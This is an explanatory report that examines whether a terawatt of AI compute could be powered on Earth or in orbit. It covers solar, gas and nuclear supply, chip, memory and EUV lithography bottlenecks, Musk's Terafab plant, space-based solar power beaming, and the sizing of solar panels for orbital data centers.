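Forethought estimates that solar power would need 5,000–10,000 km² of land per 100 GW, or 50,000–100,000 km² for a terawatt. The upper end is more realistic, because the lower end would require 93 watts of panels per square meter of land, and large solar farms usually have about 50 or less. An area of 100,000 km² is about the size of South Korea, or 1% of the Sahara.

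The world makes roughly 0.7 TW of solar panels and 2 TWh of lithium-ion batteries a year, and most of the batteries go into cars. A terawatt of off-grid solar would take six to seven years of the world's panel production and 40 years of its battery production. Batteries are also the largest expense, at 69% of the total.

Running gas turbines during long spells of bad weather reduces the need for batteries. In Forethought's version with gas backup, each kilowatt supplied takes 3.5 kilowatts of solar panels, 12 kilowatt-hours of batteries and one kilowatt of turbines that run 10% of the time.

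| For 1 TW of continuous power | Solar and batteries only | Solar, batteries and gas | World production per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 4.6 TW | 3.5 TW | About 0.7 TW |
| Batteries | 80 TWh | 12 TWh | About 2 TWh |
| Gas turbines | None | 1 TW | Somewhat under 0.08 TW |
| Cost | $20 trillion | $5.6 trillion | |

Gas backup cuts the batteries needed from 40 years of production to six, but it also requires 13 years of turbine production. Since the generators rarely run, builders could use less efficient machines such as piston engines, which are made in other factories.

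The cost difference between the two versions exaggerates the benefit of gas, because Forethought also assumes cheaper panels, cheaper batteries and a sunnier site in the gas version. At those panel and battery prices, the version without gas would cost about $15 trillion instead of $20 trillion.

Forethought estimates that solar electricity on Earth costs $463 per megawatt-hour without gas and $128 with it, but it spreads the whole cost over five years, and solar panels last much longer. Over 20 years, the $463 falls to about $116 before interest and replacement batteries. Forethought does spread construction costs on Earth over 20 years when it compares complete data centers. An argument for orbit that uses the five-year price overstates the cost of solar power on the ground.

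### Gas and nuclear power

Running a terawatt on gas alone would take over a third of the world's gas production, even with efficient plants. A constant terawatt load uses 8,760 TWh of electricity a year. Efficient plants turn about 60% of the energy in gas into electricity, so they would need 14,600 TWh of gas. Simpler on-site turbines, at 40% efficiency, would need more than half of world production. If gas were only a backup supplying 10% of the electricity, it would take about 5% of world production.

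Smaller amounts of power are much easier to supply. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that US gas production would have to rise by 10–20% to meet the country's new demand, while new export terminals need about as much again. According to the report, this is technically possible, and the main obstacles are likely to be "institutional and regulatory".

Nuclear plants run day and night and need little land, but they take a long time to build. Data center operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, compact designs that manufacturers hope to produce in series, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA. Even if all of these were built, they would supply less than 5% of a terawatt. Nishball and colleagues expect only 1–3 GW of small reactors at data centers, some time after 2030. All the world's nuclear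 plants together produce about 0.3 TW on average. Nuclear power could become important for AI in the 2040s, but it will supply little of a terawatt in the early 2030s.

### The United States, China and the Gulf

China builds power plants far faster than the United States. According to an analyst cited in Delaware Valley Journal, China connected 429 GW of capacity to its grid in 2024, about ten times the US total. After touring AI hubs in China, the technology analyst Rui Ma described energy for AI in the country as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

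The 429 GW is rated capacity, and 83% of it is wind and solar. These typically average 15–20% of their rated power, so those 356 GW produce 53–71 GW on average. Including the new coal, gas and other plants, China gained roughly 100 GW of average power that year. At this rate, adding a terawatt would take about ten years, even if factories, homes and cars used none of the new electricity. China could still support much more AI than it has today, and its companies have more trouble getting advanced chips than power.

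The Gulf states have cheap gas and strong sunlight. Saudi Arabia has more than 2 million km² of land, so the panels for a terawatt would cover less than 5% of it. But war is a serious risk in the region. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it would probably not derail the growth in compute. The IEA notes that data centers in conflict zones have already become targets.

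### Physical limits and other limits

Earth has enough sunlight and land to power a terawatt of compute, and the waste heat would become a problem for the planet only at a much larger scale. Fuel supply comes closest to being a physical limit, because running all of that compute on gas would take a large part of world gas production.

Speed is a more serious problem. If battery production grows 25% a year from 2 TWh and data centers get a quarter of it, it would take them about nine years to get the 12 TWh needed for solar with gas backup, and about seventeen to get the 80 TWh needed for solar alone. Combining grid power, gas, solar and wind would be faster than relying on any single source. But the middle path requires adding 444 GW in its last year, more than the record amount China added in 2024, and most of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce far less than their rated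 power. A terawatt on Earth therefore looks very unlikely by 2031 but possible by the late 2030s, if manufacturers expand and customers keep paying.

Price is a smaller obstacle as long as chips cost several times as much as the equipment that powers them. It would matter more if chips got much cheaper or revenue per gigawatt fell.

US grid queues result mostly from rules that regulators could change. Texas, for example, lets new power plants connect before the utility has finished all the upgrades if they agree to reduce output when lines are full. Its queue moves faster than any other in the country. Permits and moratoria are also political choices, and they are the hardest part of Musk's argument to test, because a few elections could make them much stricter or much looser.

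## Checking whether enough chips can be made

Putting data centers in space can avoid a slow grid or a county moratorium, but not a chip shortage, because every chip used in orbit is one fewer for use on the ground. Nishball and colleagues expect data centers to have tens of gigawatts of spare capacity over the next few years, because chips now limit growth more than power does.

C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, agrees. Stratechery quotes him as saying that cloud companies planned their power supply five or six years ago and now see TSMC's chips as the bottleneck.

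### The supply chain

Manufacturers make chips in factories called fabs, on silicon discs called wafers that are 300 millimeters across. A wafer start is one wafer entering production. An AI processor combines logic chips, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic quickly. Packaging joins the logic chips to the memory.

| Part of the chain | Situation | Time to expand |
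|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027 | 2–3 years for a new fab |
| Memory wafers | AI takes about 70% of world capacity by 2027, up from 12% in 2023 | About 2 years for a new fab |
| Packaging | Tight but easing | Shorter than for a fab |
| Advanced lithography machines | About 70 a year in 2026 | Just over 100 a year by 2030 |

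Most new AI processors in 2026 use TSMC's 3-nanometer process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) says that for about two years TSMC cannot add enough capacity to meet demand, because it has run out of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. A chipmaker has to build a cleanroom, install the machines and then tune the process before it can sell chips made there. Nishball and colleagues expect some relief only in 2032–2034.

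Using phone wafers for AI chips would help a little. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000, would make 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin processors, or roughly 2 GW of AI compute.

Memory is even scarcer. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory (DRAM), and the ratio is approaching four. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explains in a March 2026 interview, *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks*, that memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. The fabs they have started since will not add much supply until late 2027 or 2028.

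Packaging was the bottleneck a few years ago. TSMC now has little reason to expand packaging capacity faster than its wafer output, and outside firms such as Amkor can do some of the packaging.

### The lithography limit

Patel expects the limit to move to lithography machines by 2028 or 2029. Advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print their finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can do this. Patel calculates the number of machines per gigawatt as follows:

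1. A gigawatt of Rubin processors takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes.
2. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million passes.
3. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year.
4. One gigawatt a year therefore occupies about 3.5 machines.

The world should have about 700 EUV machines by the end of the decade. If all of them were used only for AI, they could make enough chips each year to draw 200 GW of IT power.

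The middle path in the power projection above already needs that much in 2030, when it adds 252 GW of facility power, or about 200 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25. In 2031 it adds 355 GW of IT power. That would take more than 1,200 machines, but ASML's expected output would bring the total to only about 800. Patel ignores improvements in the machines' speed for simplicity. The machines would have to run about 55% faster to close the gap, and even then none would be left to make chips for phones, laptops or ordinary servers. The slow path is much easier, because it needs about 800 machines in its last year, out of perhaps 1,200 by the mid-2030s.

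### Wafers per gigawatt

Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of compute takes 354,000 wafer starts across logic, memory and packaging, with memory making up over 60%. For a terawatt a year:

> 354,000 wafer starts per GW × 1,000 GW = 354 million wafer starts

This is about 21 times TSMC's entire output, but it includes memory, which TSMC does not make. Without memory, the total is at most about eight times TSMC's output. SpaceX's goal of 100 GW a year in orbit would take 35 million wafer starts, about twice what TSMC produces.

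At 354,000 wafers per gigawatt, a factory that starts one million wafers a month, or 12 million a year, would support about 34 GW a year.

Other estimates are lower. Patel counts 231,000 wafers per gigawatt, made up of 55,000 3-nanometer, 6,000 5-nanometer and 170,000 memory wafers. This estimate also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it is not an independent check, and packaging probably explains part of the difference. LongPort reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated in March 2026 that a terawatt a year would take 7–18 million wafer starts a month, which works out at 84,000–216,000 per gigawatt. The same factory would support 52 GW a year on Patel's figure and 56–143 GW on Bernstein's. Even on Bernstein's lowest wafer estimate, a terawatt a year would take seven such factories.

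Fab capacity is usually quoted per month and compute targets per year, so it is easy to be wrong by a factor of twelve. In an analysis of the terawatt goal, Tom's Hardware writes that about nine large fabs could make the 15.8 million HBM wafers required. Patel's figure implies 170 million memory wafers a year. If the 15.8 million is a monthly number, it comes to 190 million a year, and the two estimates roughly agree.

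### What would reduce the number of wafers

The table below starts from 354,000 wafer starts per gigawatt, 60% of them for memory, and changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Wafer starts per GW | Output of a factory starting 1 million wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 354,000 | 34 GW a year |
| Smaller chips, a third fewer non-memory wafers | 307,000 | 39 GW a year |
| Half the memory per chip | 248,000 | 48 GW a year |
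| Ordinary DRAM instead of HBM | 212,000 | 56 GW a year |
| Twice the power per chip | 177,000 | 68 GW a year |
| Twice the power and half the memory per chip | 124,000 | 97 GW a year |

Smaller chips waste less silicon, because a defect such as a speck of dust ruins only the chip it lands on. With one defect per 10 cm², about 45% of 8 cm² chips would have no defects, compared with 67% of 4 cm² chips. The real gain is smaller, since manufacturers already sell large chips with the faulty parts switched off. Splitting a model across more chips also slows it down, because data moves much more slowly between chips than within one.

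Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM has a bigger drawback, because the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel calculates that a stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same stretch of the chip's edge delivers at most 0.13. 3D DRAM is more promising, because it stacks memory cells vertically and gets many more bits out of each EUV pass. Memory makers plan to introduce it around the end of the decade, but they would have to refit their fabs.

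Doubling the power per chip has the largest effect on the wafer count, but it is also the most misleading change, because Patel estimates that it might raise each chip's performance by only 20%. A terawatt would then power half as many chips, which together would do about 60% of the work. Better energy efficiency can raise the wafer count. If a chip does the same work with half the power, a gigawatt takes twice as many wafers but also does twice as much work.

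### Terafab

Musk announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, in Austin on March 21, 2026. The project aims for up to a terawatt of computing power a year, at a cost of up to $25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026). According to fernandovd's *Terafab*, Musk said the world's chip industry makes about 2% of what his companies will need. Two percent of a terawatt is 20 GW, close to the 17 GW that AI data centers added in 2025.

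The plan was to start with 100,000 wafers a month and work up to a million. About 80% of the compute would be used in space and the rest on Earth. Jon Peddie Research describes two chips made with a 2-nanometer process, one for Tesla's cars and robots and another hardened for orbit. Nishball and colleagues report target dates of 2027 for the first wafers and 2028 for mass production.

The target of a million wafers a month is too low to meet the target of a terawatt of compute a year. Meeting both would require an average of 83 kilowatts of compute per wafer, counting the wafers used for memory. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimeter, so a wafer completely covered with working processors would draw about 71 kilowatts. The rest of the server would add to that, but using every wafer for processors would leave none for memory.

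Nishball and colleagues suggest that "terawatt" may be a brand name, like the "giga" in Tesla's Gigafactory. They also consider whether it could mean the total capacity built over 15 to 20 years, and conclude that this would barely work. Based on their own wafer figure, reaching a terawatt would take 29 years, and most of the early chips would have worn out by then.

The project has moved forward since March:

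- **June:** Terafab hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 18 years at Intel, as foundry manager. Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, puts the cost of the project at $55 billion.
- **August:** SpaceX and Tesla chose a site in Grimes County, Texas. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) reports over 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, more than five times the floor area of the world's largest building. The project's website, as Fortune (2026) describes it, promises logic, memory and packaging under one roof.
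- **October:** Intel's chief executive confirmed that Terafab will license 14A, one of Intel's most advanced processes, while Musk's team builds and runs the plant. TSMC may help with construction and rent space there but will not license its technology, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), which also says that Terafab has begun ordering machines from ASML and others. Musk denied that TSMC would take over the project, as Shilov (2026), in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, reports.
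- **December:** Construction has begun, according to Graves (2026), in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*. The first phase is still put at more than $16.8 billion.

The Intel license removes one of the main objections. Patel said in March that Musk could probably build a cleanroom in a year or two but could not quickly develop a process for making advanced chips. Terafab's staff still have to get Intel's 14A process working in a new plant. 14A is also only for logic, so Terafab needs another solution for memory, which accounts for the larger part of the wafer count. According to TechInsights (2026), it could partner with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, or develop the technology in-house.

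The first phase is also small compared with the goal. Bernstein assumes that a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month costs $35 billion. At that price, $16.8 billion buys capacity for 24,000 wafers a month, enough for about 0.8 GW of compute a year, and $55 billion buys enough for 2.7 GW a year. These figures are rough because, as Tom's Hardware points out, logic fabs are usually smaller than Bernstein assumes and memory fabs are larger.

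If the plant takes the usual two to three years to build, it will be ready between late 2028 and late 2029. That rules out the 2027 date for this site, though a smaller fab Musk has planned for Austin could make some wafers earlier. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) notes Musk's "history of over-promising on goals and timelines". In Nishball and colleagues' optimistic "Elon Musk scenario", Terafab still reaches a million wafers a month only by 2040. Only TSMC has added that much capacity in a decade.

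Terafab would also compete with other chipmakers for EUV machines. On Patel's figures, making a million wafers a month would take about 180 of them, nearly two years of ASML's output at the rate expected for 2030. Unless ASML expands, most of Terafab's chips would replace chips that TSMC or Samsung could have made.

### Can the industry expand faster than ever before?

AI companies can afford a faster expansion. The EUV machines that support a gigawatt a year cost about $1.2 billion, a few percent of the cost of a single gigawatt of data center. AI companies could pay ASML several times the current price with little effect on their total costs. Patel also thinks that suppliers have been slow mainly because they doubt the demand, with each one planning for less than its customers want. TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Large prepayments could persuade suppliers to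 plan for more, and fabs started now could be running by 2029.

Patel thinks chipmakers might also return to older 7-nanometer lines, which can run without EUV, to make AI chips if compute becomes valuable enough. The power these chips use would count fully toward a terawatt, but they would do much less computation per watt.

But even with more money, it takes time to train the people who make EUV machines. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German company Zeiss make the roughly 18 mirrors in each machine. ASML's supply chain also includes more than ten thousand companies. Chipmakers remember earlier busts too, and a fab that opens after AI spending has fallen could lose money for years.

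AI chip production has also grown much faster than the industry as a whole, because chipmakers moved capacity from phones and PCs. That can't continue for long, since when AI already takes 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, switching the rest to AI adds only 16% to AI's supply. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as the capacity of the fabs and their machines. Adding 100 EUV machines a year to a base of 700 gives growth of about 14% a year, plus any gains from faster machines and better designs.

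If AI chip production reaches 200 GW a year in 2030, which already assumes that AI gets every EUV machine, it would reach a terawatt a year around 2042 with 14% annual growth, or around 2037 with 25%. Chip supply allows a terawatt to be installed in total by the mid-2030s if AI gets most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, because 200 GW a year is enough to build and maintain a terawatt if the chips last five years. Adding a terawatt every year before the late 2030s would take a much faster expansion than any supplier has planned.

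## Choosing between beaming power to Earth and computing in orbit

Sunlight in space could power AI chips in two ways. A company can beam the energy down to data centers on Earth, or it can put the computers next to the solar panels in orbit and send down only data.

### From sunlight to the grid

Rodgers, Gertsen and colleagues (2024), in *Space-Based Solar Power*, a cost study for NASA, divide beaming into six steps:

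1. Panels or mirrors in orbit collect sunlight.
2. The satellite converts the energy to microwaves or laser light.
3. A transmitter sends the beam to Earth.
4. A ground station receives it.
5. The station converts the beam to electricity.
6. The electricity goes to the grid or into batteries.

Most of these steps lose energy, and multiplying their efficiencies gives the overall efficiency. No one has built a full-size system to measure, so the table uses assumed round numbers.

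| Step | Microwaves | Infrared laser |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight to electricity in orbit | 32% | 32% |
| Electricity to beam | 70% | 50% |
| Share of the beam that reaches the receiver | 85% | 80% |
| Beam to electricity | 80% | 50% |
| Delivery to the grid | 95% | 95% |
| **Sunlight to grid** | **14%** | **6%** |
| **Panel output to grid** | **45%** | **19%** |

The laser column assumes a clear sky. Clouds block infrared light but have little effect on microwaves.

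The NASA study supports the microwave figure. It covers two designs that each deliver 2 GW. One uses a swarm of steerable mirrors to light 11.5 km² of solar panels 99% of the time. The other has 19 km² of flat panels that produce power only 60% of the time. Sunlight in orbit carries 1.36 GW per square kilometer, so each design collects an average of 15.5 GW. If the 2 GW is also an average, each delivers 13% of the energy it collects.

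A data center in orbit uses the electricity from its solar panels directly. Beaming power to Earth for the same amount of computing takes about 2.2 times as many panels with microwaves and about five times as many with lasers.

A solar panel in space receives up to eight times as much sunlight per year as one at mid-latitudes on Earth, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Losses from beaming the power to Earth reduce this advantage to 3.6 times with microwaves and 1.5 times with lasers.

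### Why microwave antennas have to be so large

Every beam spreads as it travels, an effect called diffraction. For a round transmitter, the width of the central spot on the ground is:

> spot diameter = 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ transmitter diameter

A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, at a height of about 35,800 km. Microwaves at 2.45 gigahertz, a common choice, have a wavelength of 12.2 centimeters. With a transmitter one kilometer wide:

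> 2.44 × 0.122 m × 35,800,000 m ÷ 1,000 m ≈ 10,700 m

About 84% of the beam's power falls within this spot, so the receiver has to be almost 11 km wide. Halving the width of the transmitter doubles the required width of the receiver. Shorter waves shrink the spot, to about 4.5 km at 5.8 gigahertz.

The formula does not include the satellite's power, so a small power station needs antennas as large as a big one does. The receiver in the example covers 90 km². It would supply 22 watts per square meter of land at 2 GW but only about one at 100 MW, while the solar farms considered earlier average about 14. Most microwave designs are therefore for gigawatts. A terawatt would take 500 of the 2 GW receivers on 45,000 km², roughly half the land that off-grid solar would need.

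Infrared light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimeter, so diffraction hardly matters. Overview Energy, a startup in Virginia, makes its beam wide on purpose to keep it from harming anyone. It plans to light up existing solar farms at night with a beam a kilometer across, according to *This far-out idea could enable solar panels to work at night* (2026). Keeping the intensity safe also limits the power. At the intensity of full sunlight, such a beam would carry about 0.8 GW, and a solar farm would turn less than half of that into electricity.

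### What beamed power would cost

Rodgers and colleagues assume that their two systems operate from 2050 to 2080, and compare them with renewable power on Earth at $20–50 per megawatt-hour.

| Assumptions | Mirror swarm, per MWh | Flat panels, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| More of today's costs and capabilities | About $3,200 | About $7,200 |
| Baseline | $610 | $1,590 |
| Much cheaper launches or electric propulsion | About $200 | About $500 |
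| Several improvements together | $30 | $80 |

Launches account for more than 70% of the baseline cost. The mirror swarm needs 2,321 launches, and 12 out of every 13 carry only fuel for the trip from low orbit to geostationary orbit. The other launches, about 180, carry 100 tonnes each. Together they carry three times the mass of the satellite, because the study assumes that the system runs for thirty years and its hardware is replaced every ten.

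The bottom row combines launches at $500 per kilogram, electric thrusters for the trip to high orbit, hardware that lasts 15 years, cheaper repair craft and more efficient mass production.

Advocates of beaming objected to the baseline. John Mankins, who led an earlier NASA study, told SpaceNews that it combined "the worst possible of the worst possible cases from years ago". He considered $1,000 per kilogram too high a launch price for the 2040s and argued that electric propulsion would eliminate the need for most of the refueling flights. He has a stake in the question, since the mirror swarm is adapted from one of his designs.

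The objection to the refueling flights is sound, because commercial satellites already use electric thrusters to reach geostationary orbit. But the study's mass estimate is optimistically low. The mirror swarm weighs 5,900 tonnes, or about 0.5 kilograms per square meter of solar panel, while a Starlink v2 internet satellite weighs about 12 kilograms per square meter by the study's figures. The comparison is rough because Starlink satellites also carry communications equipment, but a power satellite five times as heavy as planned would cost five times as much to launch.

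Data centers can accept higher prices than the $20–50 of renewable power, since they already pay $110–170 for on-site gas power. The mirror swarm, at $200, would be only a little too expensive for them, but the baseline, at $610, would add several billion dollars a year to the cost of running a gigawatt data center. Other studies cited by Rodgers and colleagues estimate $50–70. The estimates vary this widely because nobody has built any of the main parts at scale.

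### Tests so far

In 2023, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tested a small microwave transmitter in orbit and detected its signal on the ground. The received power was less than a tenth of a microwatt, and a gigawatt is more than ten quadrillion times that. The test showed that a lightweight antenna array can work in space and direct a beam at Earth, but it did not show that one can deliver useful power. Caltech's president, Thomas Rosenbaum, called commercial power from space "still a future prospect".

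Tests on the ground have moved more power over much shorter distances. In 2015, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries sent 10 kilowatts over 500 meters.

The European Space Agency has studied beaming in a program called SOLARIS, which received three years of funding in late 2022. The proposal included a demonstration in orbit around 2030 and a first working power station by 2040. The consulting firm Roland Berger estimated that one satellite would cost a total of €15.6 billion over 30 years with substantial technical advances and €64.5 billion without them. Another firm, Frazer-Nash, estimated that 54 satellites would cost €418 billion and bring Europe €601 billion in benefits. Those 54 satellites would cost about €3.5 trillion at Roland Berger's higher figure.

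### Contracts with data centers

For decades, beaming companies lacked customers who need a lot of power soon and can pay more than a utility. Data centers are such customers. In April 2026, Meta signed an agreement with Overview Energy for up to 1 GW. The agreement gives Meta early access to the capacity, but The Next Web's *Meta signs a deal to beam solar energy from space* points out that nothing guarantees the system will exist. That makes it weaker than a contract to secure the company's first gigawatt, which is how *This far-out idea could enable solar panels to work at night* describes it.

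Overview has sent power to the ground from an airplane. The company plans to test equipment on another company's satellite in 2027 and launch its own demonstration satellite to low orbit in 2028 (Foust, 2026, *Can data centers close the case for space-based solar power?*). Commercial service from geostationary orbit should follow in 2030.

The size of the satellites makes a full gigawatt in 2030 very unlikely. Each would cover about two football fields, or 10,700 m², and collect about 15 MW of sunlight. At the 6% efficiency in the table, it would deliver 0.9 MW. Meta's gigawatt would take about 1,100 satellites, and a terawatt would take more than a million.

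In September 2026, the startup Virtus Solis agreed to sell 100 MW of microwave power for 20 years to Brae Systems, which is developing underwater data centers. The deal includes an option for another 150 MW, which the headline of the press release counts in its total of 250 MW. Virtus Solis values the deal, including the option, at several billion dollars. If that means $2–5 billion, the price is $46–114 per megawatt-hour, a small fraction of NASA's baseline.

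Virtus Solis wants to build its satellites from mass-produced modules that each transmit one kilowatt. With the losses in the table, delivering 100 MW would take about 155,000 modules in view of the Illinois receiver at any given time. Foust reports that the company expects one production line to make a million modules a year. The company's first public demonstration is due in March 2027, so the contract predates any public evidence that the technology works.

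### Why others put the computers in orbit

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues chose computing in orbit to avoid sending power to Earth. Sending data is much easier. In *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate that 2 MW of computers running trained AI models would typically send about 20 gigabits per second to the ground, which one Starlink satellite can handle. They consider sending data far safer and more energy-efficient than beaming megawatts of power.

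Computing satellites can also use lower orbits, which are cheaper to reach. A beaming satellite in low orbit passes over a receiver in minutes, so continuous power requires either a high orbit or many satellites and receivers. A computing satellite can work throughout its orbit and relay its results through other satellites.

SpaceX gives the difficulty of finding power on Earth as its reason for computing in orbit, but this is an equally good argument for beaming power to Earth. Local opposition to data centers is a better argument for computing in orbit, because beaming power still requires data centers on the ground. According to Foust, dozens of local referenda stopped or paused data center construction in the November 2026 elections.

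The startup Aetherflux switched from beaming power to Earth to computing in orbit. Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the trading company Robinhood, announced it in 2024 with a plan to beam power by infrared laser from low orbit to receivers about 10 meters wide. The first customers would have been military bases and remote sites. In December 2025, the company announced a computing satellite for early 2027. ISS Tracker's *Space-based solar power startup Aetherflux enters orbital data center race* describes it as the company's first commercially viable one. In May 2026, the company renamed itself Cowboy Space Corporation and raised $275 million, after raising about $60 million as a beaming company. It now wants to launch up to 20,000 computing satellites on its own rockets.

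Money probably explains much of the change. By the earlier estimate, a kilowatt of AI computing earns $12,000–13,000 a year, while a kilowatt of electricity sold at $150 per megawatt-hour earns about $1,300. Most of the computing revenue has to pay for chips, so the difference in profit is much smaller, but computing has a larger market than supplying power to remote bases, and investors are keener on it. The company has not abandoned beaming completely, and a satellite it launched in October 2026 is meant to test sending power to the ground by laser.

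### The reply from those who favor beaming

Berte (2026), in *Why AI's energy future depends on power from space*, argues that energy is only part of the problem, because cooling, maintaining and replacing hardware are harder in orbit than on the ground, where technicians can repair and upgrade servers. Berte founded Overview Energy and so has a stake in this conclusion, but the point about replacing hardware is strong.

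AI chips become outdated within a few years, and when an orbital data center is retired, its solar panels are usually retired with it. If computing satellites last five years and power satellites fifteen, as in NASA's favorable case, a kilowatt of computing in orbit would use three sets of panels over fifteen years. Microwave beaming would need the equivalent of 2.2 sets, and laser beaming about five. Microwave beaming would therefore need the fewest panels despite its losses, but its satellites also need huge transmitters and have to reach a higher orbit.

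The harder problem for microwave systems is that they have to be close to full size before they deliver a useful amount of power. A company can add computing satellites one at a time and earn money from each. Starcloud, for example, ran an AI model on a single chip in orbit. Laser systems can also start small, but they lose much more energy than microwave systems.

Beamed power can also serve any user. Overview wants to switch its beams between solar farms as demand changes, and Berte lists factories, desalination and hydrogen production as other customers. If demand for AI fell, the operator of a power satellite could still sell to them, though many would compare its price with that of ordinary grid power and pay less than a data center that needs power quickly.

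## Sizing the solar panels and radiators of an orbital data center

A computing satellite has to generate its own electricity and get rid of its own heat. Nearly every watt from the solar panels turns into heat in a chip, a pump or a power converter, so a satellite that uses 100 kilowatts also needs about 100 kilowatts of cooling. Sizing the satellite means calculating the areas of solar panel and radiator needed per kilowatt. Most differences between published figures come from assumptions about aging, temperature and mass.

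### From sunlight to steady power

Sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun carries 1,361 watts per square meter. Forethought calculates how much of this becomes steady electricity, using panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink V3 internet satellites:

| Step | Multiply by | Watts per m² left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | | 1,361 |
| Conversion in silicon cells | 0.20 | 272 |
| Gaps between cells, wiring, heat and power conversion | 0.721 | 196 |
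| Time in sunlight | 0.95 | 186 |
| Five years of aging at 8% a year | 0.659 | 123 |

Each kilowatt of steady power therefore takes 8.1 m² of panel (1,000 W ÷ 123 W/m²). A Starlink V3 has 257 m² of panel, which produces about 50 kilowatts in full sunlight when new but could support only 32 kilowatts around the clock after five years.

Estimates of the power a new panel produces per square meter vary because researchers subtract different losses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that 22% efficient cells cover 90% of the panel on an earlier Starlink satellite, which gives about 270 W/m² before losses from heat or wiring. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses 300 W/m². A panel in a vacuum has no air to cool it, and heat makes its cells less efficient. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*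 (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) gives an efficiency of 20% for thin silicon cells at 25°C and 15.5% at 85°C.

Aging is the largest uncertainty. Forethought bases its estimate of an 8% annual loss on small satellites with very little protective glass, whose silicon cells lost 10–15% of their output in the first six months. At that pace they would lose 19–28% a year, so the 8% figure holds only if the damage slows considerably. Turyshev assumes a loss of only 15% over the satellite's life. Using that assumption would cut the area per kilowatt from 8.1 to 6.3 m².

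An operator may not need extra panel area to compensate for aging. Forethought expects about 9% of the chips to fail each year, and no technician can replace them. After five years, 62% of the chips would still work and the panels would produce 66% of their original power. A satellite sized at 5.4 m² per kilowatt at launch could lose computing capacity gradually without running short of power. A projection therefore has to state whether its terawatt is the capacity at launch or at the end of the satellites' lives.

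The time in shadow depends on the orbit. The 95% in the table is slightly pessimistic for a dawn-dusk orbit, where 35 minutes of shadow a day would leave almost 98%. For other orbits, Turyshev gives a formula that includes the energy lost in batteries:

> panel output needed ÷ power used = 1 + (1 − f) ÷ (f × battery efficiency)

Here f is the fraction of time in sunlight. With 90% efficient batteries, the result is 1.06 for f = 0.95 and 1.74 for f = 0.6, which is typical of an ordinary low orbit. A data center in the ordinary orbit needs almost two thirds more panels than one at f = 0.95. Its batteries must also survive about 30,000 charging cycles in five years.

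### Silicon or space-grade cells

Satellites traditionally use triple-junction cells, which stack three semiconductors that each absorb a different part of the spectrum. They convert about 30% of sunlight into electricity and degrade very little. The ones on Gaofen-3, a Chinese radar satellite, lost 1.4% of their output in eight years. Panels of this type on the International Space Station produce about 407 W/m², according to Gaalema and colleagues, so generating a kilowatt in a dawn-dusk orbit would take only about 2.6 m².

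Their price rules them out for data centers. Forethought puts triple-junction cells at $50–100 per watt and ordinary silicon cells at $0.20–0.50. For one kilowatt of steady power over five years:

- **Silicon:** 1,600 watts of new cells, or $320–800
- **Triple-junction:** 1,060 watts of new cells, or $53,000–106,000

A complete data center on Earth costs about $46,000 per kilowatt, including the chips. A fifteen-year life for solar cells is of little use on a satellite whose processors are outdated after five years.

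Finished silicon panels may cost much more than the cells in them. Forethought assumes $0.75 per watt, or $1,200 per kilowatt of steady power. Gaalema and colleagues estimate $10–30 per watt for Starlink-type panels, or $16,000–48,000 per steady kilowatt, though they describe their prices as very rough. This difference could determine whether computing in orbit is affordable. SpaceX plans to make its own silicon ingots, wafers and cells at a factory in Bastrop, Texas, by the end of 2027, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026).

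### Three to five times, or eight times

Forethought estimates that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces 3–5 times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Google's figure of "up to 8×" is relative to a mid-latitude site, so both can be right.

Manufacturers rate solar panels under 1,000 W/m² of light. At a good site on the ground, a panel averages 28% of its rated output, as if it received 280 W/m² day and night. In orbit, it receives 1,361 W/m² for 95% of the time, an average of 1,293 W/m². The same panel therefore produces 4.6 times as much energy in orbit as on the ground, but faster aging in orbit lowers this ratio to about 3.8 over five years.

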